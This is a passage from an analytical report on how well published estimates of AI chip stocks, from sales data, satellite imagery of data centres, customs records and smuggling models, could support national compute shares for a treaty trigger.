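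Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because it was far more detailed and the firm knows more about semiconductors. Both are fair reasons to give it more weight, but a detailed estimate can still be wrong, and outsiders cannot check this one.

The 90% interval, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, does not reflect this doubt. Bernstein's estimate falls below it, and the Commerce Department's is at most a third of its lower end. The interval should include Bernstein's figure unless there is a strong reason to reject it. The simulation varied the chips' specifications and allowed for some error around the preferred unit counts, but it gave little or no weight to the possibility that SemiAnalysis was wrong and another source was right.

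In a note to its data, Epoch AI calls the Huawei intervals "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally. The quarterly figures need the same caution. The January table has exactly 50,000 910Bs and 150,000 910Cs in every quarter of 2025. Iraq's oil ministry once aroused suspicion with numbers nearly as steady, but Epoch AI seems only to have divided an annual estimate by four. A treaty official who used these figures to work out when a threshold was crossed would be relying on a quarterly pattern that nobody had observed.

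The dispute matters less for a worldwide count. Replacing Epoch AI's Huawei estimate for 2025 with the Commerce Department's would remove roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of the world total. That difference would affect a trigger only if the ratifying states were already close to it, but it would matter much more for a limit on China's own stock.

### A Chinese company that publishes its numbers

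Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, gives the number of units sold in its annual report, which Nvidia does not. It sold 117,436 units across all products in 2025. To estimate sales of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre chip, Epoch AI subtracted the small chips that the company sells for use in other devices. Those brought in 3.39 million yuan, or about 7,200 chips at the 2024 price of about 471 yuan each. That leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

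The calculation for 2024 is shakier, though the amounts involved are too small to affect a treaty. Epoch AI treats Cambricon's entire production that year, about 25,000 units, as Siyuan 590s, although the production figure also covers the small chips. This can only be right if nearly all the small chips sold in 2024 came from existing stock. The price of 471 yuan depends on the same assumption. Outside analysts also estimated 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for 2024, which supports Epoch AI's figure if they did not work from the same production data.

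Some of China's chips are therefore harder to count than others. Listed companies in either country have public records, but there are hardly any for Huawei, which designed most of the Chinese-designed compute in the database. No company's accounts show chips smuggled into China as sales there, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a separate, much wider range for them.

### What SemiAnalysis publishes and what it sells

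SemiAnalysis is the source for many of these estimates. It publishes free and subscriber-only articles, and sells detailed models of AI chip production and of individual data centres. Epoch AI uses the free articles for the prices of the H100 and Blackwell racks, Huawei's output by model, and a cost of about $4,000 for a Trainium2.

But outsiders mostly see analysts' results, not how they reached them. According to You and colleagues, SemiAnalysis published how fast Trainium production had grown but not how many chips Amazon had. Epoch AI measured the bars in one of SemiAnalysis's charts and calculated that Trainium2 production in 2025 was about four times that in 2024. It could then divide Amazon's disclosed total between the two years, but it could not learn how SemiAnalysis had arrived at the growth rate.

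SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason not to publish its model, since clients would not pay for one that anyone could download. Similarly, most of OPEC's secondary sources had not published their methods when Mollet and Al Muhanna interviewed them. Analysts with paying clients and confidential contacts may well know more than a group that works from public documents, such as Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the group's work is no substitute for proprietary research.

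A treaty that used both organisations would therefore have one source it could check and another, SemiAnalysis, that might be better informed. The first relies on SemiAnalysis, especially where company accounts are weak. Nvidia's revenue would give a usable estimate without SemiAnalysis, although the prices would be less certain. But the 910C estimate for 2025 is little more than SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000, rounded down to 600,000.

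### Wafers, packaging and memory

Analysts can also count chips from the supply side. Factories print processors on silicon wafers, cut the wafers into dies, and join the dies to memory in a process called advanced packaging. Few companies can do any of these steps well enough, so their capacity limits how many AI chips anyone can make.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $4.87 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, its most advanced. At about $20,000 each, that is 244,000 wafers, while SemiAnalysis had estimated 215,000. Epoch AI's estimates for the four quarters of 2025 were higher than SemiAnalysis's by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. These gaps are small compared with those in the Huawei estimates, but they all go in the same direction, which suggests a persistent cause. Epoch AI suspects that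 its fixed price of $20,000 may be too low.

The group calculates how many components each designer used from the group's own chip sales data, so the comparison does not provide a second, independent count of AI chips. It could still reveal an impossible result, such as more chips than the world's packaging plants could have handled. It would not have helped much with Huawei, whose chips are not included in the components data.

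Supply-side research can also find chips that sales figures miss. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China once the United States allowed the exports. No customer had bought these chips, so the sales database did not count them. A treaty that counted them would need a rule for whether to assign them to the United States or China.

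### The correction of April 2026

On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error in its database of chip owners. According to the database's *Changelog*, Epoch AI had given Oracle's Nvidia chips their own entry but had not properly subtracted them from the category for other owners. The database therefore counted many of them twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The separate database of chip sales did not have the error, and the correction brought the two databases into line.

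An error of this size could decide whether a treaty was in force. In the earlier example, the trigger was 55% and the ratifying states held 56%. If the estimated world total were 5% too high, their share would appear to be 53.3%, below the trigger. If the double-counted chips belonged to a ratifying state, the error would raise the apparent share instead.

No one could have detected the subtraction error from the 90% intervals. The group did find the error, and announced it with a date and a size. OPEC's secondary sources publish no comparable log, so outsiders cannot tell whether they make fewer mistakes or only disclose fewer. A treaty could reduce the risk of such errors by requiring a second team to recalculate the total before the official announces it, as the IMO rechecked its tonnage figures in 2015.

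### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the group's first world total, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, in January 2026. By May, the total in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) was about 20 million. Most of the increase came from the last months of 2025, which the January data only partly covered. The number of chips sold by then was also about 20 million, but only because the many chips weaker than an H100 happened to offset the stronger ones.

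The total of 20 million counts chips sold by the end of 2025, not all of which were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Counting only chips in use would therefore lower the total by 4 million to 8 million, a much larger change than the April correction. It would change national shares less, because every country's figure would fall, though the figures for countries that had bought most recently would fall the most.

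The total also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and those that Intel, Cerebras and Groq sell to others. Epoch AI believes that the chips it does not track make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, but it admits that this judgement rests partly on the absence of news about them. All five companies are American, so if most of their chips are in the United States, leaving them out lowers the estimated American share.

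The figure for the end of 2025 is already badly out of date. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, they would add about 33 million, bringing the total to roughly 53 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation from the group's published figures, and a delay in Nvidia's next generation of chips could make it too high. But a treaty could not use a total even six months old, and would have to set one date for counting every country's chips.

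Epoch AI updated its chip sales data on 24 November 2026, according to *AI chips*, a list of its work on the subject. The additions it announced that autumn supplement the revenue method. One is a database that uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Another, the Inference Performance Index, rates how well chips run AI models, taking account of speed, memory and the links between chips.

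The index could matter to a treaty because it gives different results from the H100-equivalent. In one year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times by the index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Newer chips evidently have a larger advantage over older ones on the index than on rated speed alone, so a country that had bought most of its chips recently would have a larger share under the index. Analysts will probably keep improving their units, and each improvement would shift national shares even if every country's chips stayed the same. The treaty would need to name the unit and its version, and say who may change it.

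## Finding which country the chips are in

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but their accounts rarely show where the chips went. A buyer in Singapore may install its servers in Malaysia and rent them to a company in China.

To locate the chips, analysts use customs records, satellite images, building permits and lists of known computing clusters. They also have to decide whether to assign each chip to the country where it is located, where its owner is headquartered, or where the firm using it is based. Some published national shares differ mainly because analysts assign chips differently.

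### Customs records

Epoch AI released its customs-based database, the AI Chip Imports explorer, on 27 October 2026. *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, reports the main result that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The explorer combines customs records from many countries with estimates of domestic production. Without the production estimates, China's share would be far too low, because chips that Huawei makes and sells in China never appear as imports. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed.

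Customs records cover shipments to sites that no journalist or satellite analyst has found. But governments compile them from traders' declarations, so they are a kind of self-report, and two governments can record the same trade very differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia.

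### From cooling fans to chips at Horinger

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, though not the chips inside. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by three features: cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It buys high-resolution images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. To count the fans on a cooling unit, it needs images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

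In the United States, building permits provide a good deal of additional information. A data centre normally also needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and this permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Other countries publish fewer of these documents.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied the method to Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, using images and only a few official notices. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because its buildings have only a few cooling towers, and AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones. The remaining zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment.

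They then estimated how much computing equipment the cooling could support:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of each unit with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The result for the four buildings together was 286 megawatts (MW).

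A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers looked for signs of activity. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear only when a fan is turning, because the satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the group's database, also mentions cars parked in front of one building. The first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. Epoch AI expected the fourth to start in late December.

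The three running buildings account for about 224 of the 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use, which gives 170 MW. To work out which chips that power supplies, it assumes that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them, and looks up what Huawei was selling at the time. The answer is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Using 0.76 of an H100 for each 910C and 0.34 for each 910B:

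105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 = about 82,500 H100-equivalents

Cottier and Bye give 81,000, and the difference is small enough that it could come from rounding. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper end is almost four times the lower.

Two of the steps rely on data other than images. The 76% is an occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, not for Huawei's buildings. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 if Huawei had filled every rack and fall to about 53,000 if it had filled half. The types of chip come from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, which follow SemiAnalysis for the 910C, so the Horinger figure is not a fully independent check on those estimates. The satellite evidence would still expose a gross error, for example if the site had room for more chips than Huawei was estimated to have sold. Cottier and Bye made this comparison and found that Horinger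 had used about 11% of all 910Cs, which is plausible.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. China probably has around 2 million H100-equivalents on its territory. Even if every site were as large as Horinger, an analyst would need to find about 25 of them to count all that compute. Most sites must be smaller, and so attract less attention.

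### How well the satellite estimates have held up

Epoch AI has compared its cooling model with capacities known from other sources. In the two cases where it had the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit stated how much water the towers could handle, which converts to about 212 MW.

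In other cases the group had a less direct reference, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips. The model's results were 77% to 118% of those values. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model after seeing larger errors against the reference data, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy, much as the match with Nvidia's Hopper shipments overstated the accuracy of the sales model. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that four-fifths of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually have between about 70 and 140 MW.

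The largest error it describes was at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. The mistake was easy to notice because it was so large, but an error of 30% would have gone unnoticed.

Several independent sources give more protection. For OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, the group had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. None of these examples is a foreign site, and analysts will seldom have six sources for a Chinese one.

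Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less common as chips produce more heat, but a government that wanted to hide compute could choose one or spread its chips over many small sites.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are in the United States, and to balance the list, Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than it does in the United States. The database can't provide national shares because a count by country would partly reflect those choices.

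*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, describes satellite images as one possible way to verify AI agreements, alongside others. This view is reasonable, but the study is not an independent check on Epoch AI's numbers, because it draws on the same database, which its author helped build.

Outsiders could still buy detailed pictures of Chinese sites in the second half of 2026, since the Horinger study used one that Vantor took on 18 August. A treaty that relied on such pictures would need a few private companies, and the governments that regulate them, to keep allowing the sales.

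### A list of known clusters

A third method is to add up all the large AI computers that have been publicly reported. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, did this for about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They searched company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and Epoch AI's data on notable AI models. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance.

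Pilz and colleagues found systems that they estimate made up 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance, and China had about 15%.

A small sample can give accurate shares if analysts miss the same proportion everywhere, but the list's coverage was very uneven. It had 43% of Meta's compute, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It included 20% to 37% of all H100s produced, but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China.

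Suppose the list covered 10% of China's capacity and 15% of everyone else's. Dividing each share by its coverage gives:

- United States: 75 ÷ 0.15 = 500
- China: 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150
- all others: 10 ÷ 0.15 = 67

The total is 717, so the American share would really be 70% and the Chinese share 21%. Pilz and colleagues believe their shares are broadly right, and a comparison with an estimate by the market research firm IDC gives them some support. Their Chinese systems also covered between 10% and 20% of IDC's total for China. But that range is wide enough to include the example above. They warn that adding a single system could change the distribution significantly. China's share in their data rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell again, and they don't know whether its actual share did the same.

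The shares also depend on the unit. The figures of 75% and 15% compare 16-bit speeds. Pilz and colleagues also converted the systems to H100-equivalents and got 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. These add up to 1.01 million without the remaining countries, so China's share in this unit is at most 11%. It is probably lower because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A chip without that speedup counts for half as many H100s in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and the Chinese systems on the list seem to contain more such chips.

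Measured in H100-equivalents, China's share is nearly the same in the cluster list and the imports explorer. The gap is wider for the United States, whose share on the cluster list rises to nearly 80% in this unit, compared with 72% in the explorer.

### An American data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with 200,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and rents all of it to a Chinese firm. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the site has 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of a world total of 20 million.

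| Rule | Who gets the 2.5% | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Customs records, satellite images, permits |
| Owner's headquarters | United States | Company accounts |
| Use | China | Rental contracts, mostly secret |

If each government declared its own total using whichever rule suited it, the same chips could appear in three countries' figures, making the national shares add up to more than 100%, or in none. A treaty with a trigger would have to specify the rule, because the rule determines which country's ratification adds these chips to the count.

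Chinese companies use chips abroad in this way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute they rent in other countries. It identifies the biggest unknown as a cluster in Johor connected with the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of that region's planned compute in contracts of five to seven years, which will cover most of the chips' useful life.

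None of the three rules fully identifies who controls the site. The Malaysian government could send inspectors or cut off the electricity, while the American government could order the company to end the lease. The Chinese government has no power over the building but could tell the tenant what to do with the models it trains there. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that headquarters and territory also give different results in the wider AI industry. They linked Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain through companies headquartered there, but to only one through activity on its territory. For Vietnam, they found one position by headquarters and four by territory. They conclude that neither connection establishes government control on its own.

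Each rule also leaves some cases unsettled. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American law generally allows such rentals if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who told them most of the directors were based in China. A rule based on registered headquarters would assign these chips to Singapore, though a court that looked at who financed and ran the company might well disagree.

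Hong Kong is hard to classify under a rule that counts chips by location, because it is part of China but has its own customs service. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as an H100, so the stockpile alone could raise the count of compute on Chinese territory by almost a third.

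Location verification could eventually provide better evidence for a location rule. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes it as a group of methods that help regulators determine where a chip physically is. CSET researchers assessed it as a way to enforce American export controls, but the same information would help divide a world total among countries.

### How much compute Chinese firms use

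Use is the hardest of the three to measure. Epoch AI points out that its database of chip owners doesn't track usage, and that most developers of the leading AI models don't own the chips they rely on.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to add everything up in April 2026:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
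| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The chips in the first three rows are in China. They total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million in Epoch AI's world total. Counting chips by who uses them instead of where they are adds the rented chips, which raises China's share to 14%.

The rental figure is also the least reliable. It comes from a simulation that combines guesses about individual clusters with a multiplier for undiscovered access, and it ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would give any indication.

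A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different writer, who worked out how much compute China's AI companies would need for their workloads. That figure was also about 2.8 million. The two writers had worked separately and compared notes only afterwards, so the match gives the total some support. The support is weak because the second writer concedes that the method involves even more guesswork, and the 90% interval around the first estimate runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The second estimate also doesn't support the split between chips at home and chips abroad, because workloads don't reveal where the chips are.

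*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* is more cautious and gives only bounds. It finds that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Adding the 1.8 million in China puts the country's share of the world's AI compute, measured by use, between 12% and 54%. The upper figure is hardly plausible, since Chinese firms would have to be renting nearly half the world's AI compute without anyone being able to show it, but the published data don't rule it out.

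A share based on use could also change quickly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, expect more American legislation on Chinese access to AI chips, including a bill to restrict remote access. If the bill passed and firms obeyed it, China's share by use could fall by several percentage points without any chip moving.

### The national shares compared

The table puts the published shares next to those calculated from ChinaTalk's figures.

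| Estimate | Date | United States | China | Coverage | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity | Location |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Compute added since 2022 | Location |
| ChinaTalk, without rentals | April 2026 | – | 9% | China only | Location |
| Epoch AI, five largest owners | End of 2025 | 71% | – | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle only | Owner |
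| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | End of 2025 | about 80% | – | Main American cloud companies only | Owner |
| ChinaTalk, with rentals | April 2026 | – | 14% | China only | Use |

The two highest figures for China, 15% and 14%, are close only by coincidence. The first counts chips in China by their 16-bit speed, while the second uses 8-bit speed and includes about a million H100-equivalents in other countries. When all three estimates count only chips located in China and measure them in H100-equivalents, they put China's share at roughly 9% to 11%. OPEC's secondary sources have sometimes differed more than this on Iraqi oil. But the three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's figures for Huawei and legal imports, and some members of Epoch AI worked on the cluster list.

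The United States has a larger share of the world's AI compute by ownership than by location. If American cloud companies own 80% of the total and only 72% is in the United States, they must have at least 8% of the total abroad, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods. The American share by ownership is probably above 80%, since some American owners are not cloud companies.

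None of these sources gives a 90% interval for a country's share under a location rule. Epoch AI's summary reports the 72% and the 10% without intervals.

### The Chinese government's own figure

Data on China are sparser than data on the United States under every rule. In a 2026 study, staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, treated the Chinese part of Epoch AI's list of clusters as a lower bound, citing its limited coverage and the general opacity of information about China's computing infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies may keep quiet even about legally imported chips to avoid attention from American regulators.

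China publishes a national total for its AI compute. Data released at an official industry conference put it at 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured at 16-bit precision (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and 788 exaflops is the combined rated speed of about 800,000 H100s. The cluster list included 190 exaflops in China three months earlier, about a quarter of the official total.

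IDC expected the total to reach 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate for a few months later is much higher, at 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. The units don't match exactly, and China added chips in the meantime. Owners of smuggled chips also have good reason not to declare them, and ChinaTalk's figure for those chips alone would cover more than half of the gap.

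## Estimating smuggled and undeclared chips

American export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China without a licence. Smugglers don't report the chips they bring in, and their customers have little reason to either. Analysts therefore start from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found and estimate how many more chips were smuggled. Their totals run to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

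### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives two separate estimates of the compute smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first starts from a list of alleged cases that together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that compute. One is the American prosecution of several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over servers worth $2.5 billion. The other involves about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented servers to Alibaba.

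The calculation is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that became public

The second term is below 100% because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may have ended up outside China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that more than half of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch AI assumes that 50–100% of these servers and 0–100% of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Taking the midpoint of each range and counting the smaller cases in full gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reporting, which leaves roughly 153,000.

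The last term, the detection rate, matters most. This is what the 153,000 becomes at different rates:

| Share of smuggling that became public | Estimated total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation varies all the inputs at once and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as in the table, gives almost the same range.

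Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier sales. This is reasonable, but it does little to show whether the rate is 15% or 50%. Epoch AI's report gives two upper limits for its range, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

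The evidence on North Korea's fuel imports had a similar weakness, but the main doubt was whether tankers sailed one-third full or completely full, which is a threefold range, compared with sixfold or eightfold here. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. On the rough figures above, that requires a detection rate below about 51%, but Epoch AI's own range includes higher rates.

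Random checks would give a better estimate. If inspectors picked 1,000 exported chips at random and could not find 100 of them, they would know that about 10% of all exported chips were missing, without guessing how many smugglers had escaped notice. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes something close to this. It recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, partly because the results would show how much smuggling there is.

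### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's second estimate starts inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal and dealers need to attract customers. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then allows for chips that bypass the dealers. If 75 sellers moved 1,600 chips each, and 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, the total for the year would be:

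75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 = about 146,000 chips

The 82% is Epoch AI's median. The other two numbers are illustrative values from the middle of wide ranges. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, with sales of 204 to 12,000 chips each. These ranges are based mostly on journalism. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reports gave a number and it did not know whether the market had grown or shrunk.

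This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because indictments include specific quantities. The result is a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blend is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight, because both estimates have long upper tails. A draw of 2 million from one estimate raises the average a lot, and no draw can lower it as much, because the number of smuggled chips can't be negative.

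Averaging also narrowed the interval. The upper end of each separate estimate is nine or ten times the lower end, but in the combined estimate it is five and a half times. Narrowing the interval this much assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five cases are on both lists. The seller estimate also draws on a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in sales during 2025, and some of the servers sold may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

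### Three estimates with a common ancestor

Epoch AI compares its result with two others, from CNAS and ChinaTalk. All three are medians in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000 to 599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (taken from CNAS) | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

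Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, though each median is well inside the other's interval. Their chip counts are closer, at about 466,000 and 378,000. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100s each.

The agreement is weak confirmation because the estimates share data and methods. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of about 140,000 chips from CNAS and added its own simulation for 2025, modelled on the CNAS one. Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and their sales largely from CNAS, and describes the CNAS model as a strong inspiration. It also thanks the CNAS and ChinaTalk analysts for their feedback. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, Epoch AI's second estimate has the same error.

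ChinaTalk also seems to have changed the CNAS number slightly when it borrowed it. It counted the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that smugglers bring in the best chips available. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, so the table lists 103,000 H100-equivalents for CNAS. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

The CNAS estimate was based on thin evidence, as CNAS acknowledges. It started from reporting by six news outlets. As a check, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called these data "patchy and likely unreliable", since sellers can claim any stock they like. The estimate's interval, 13,000 to 599,000, was so wide that almost any later estimate would have appeared consistent with it.

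All three also depend on what becomes public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. A 30% increase from one news story is a bad sign, because a model that allows for undiscovered cases should already account for some of them surfacing. A new case may mean only that investigators have found a larger share of the same total. OPEC's secondary sources also revise their figures, but a single discovery rarely changes their estimate of a country's output by 30%.

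### What this does to China's share

Epoch AI says 660,000 H100-equivalents are roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. It also estimates that China legally bought or domestically made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Smuggled compute | China's total | Share of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.49 million | 6.8% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 8.5% |
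| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.80 million | 12.7% |

The world total stays the same in every row because Nvidia's revenue already includes these chips, whoever bought them first. Smuggling only moves them from one country's count to another's. According to its changelog, Epoch AI's database of chip owners left smuggled chips out of its figures for China until 30 April 2026, the day after the study came out.

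Suppose a treaty takes effect when the ratifying states' combined share reaches 55%, China has ratified, and the other ratifying states hold 45%. Adding China's share would bring the total to 51.8% under the low smuggling estimate and 57.7% under the high one, so the choice of estimate alone would determine whether the treaty was in force. The difference would be smaller if the smuggled chips would otherwise have counted towards another ratifying state, such as Malaysia.

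The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain, mainly because Huawei's production is disputed. But smuggling is the largest source of doubt about how many chips are in China. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for smuggled chips spans more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 540,000 for Chinese-made chips and 175,000 for legal imports.

China's official total may already include some of the smuggled chips. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, 50% more than IDC had expected. If that figure measures 16-bit performance, as the official figure for June does, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, or 400,000 more than Epoch AI's count excluding smuggled chips. The difference could come from smuggled chips, chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, or exaggeration.

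### Evidence from trade statistics

Testing these estimates would require data from sources other than indictments and reporters. The best so far is a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade, which Juniewicz published in September 2026. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's April study, so this is new evidence from the same analyst.

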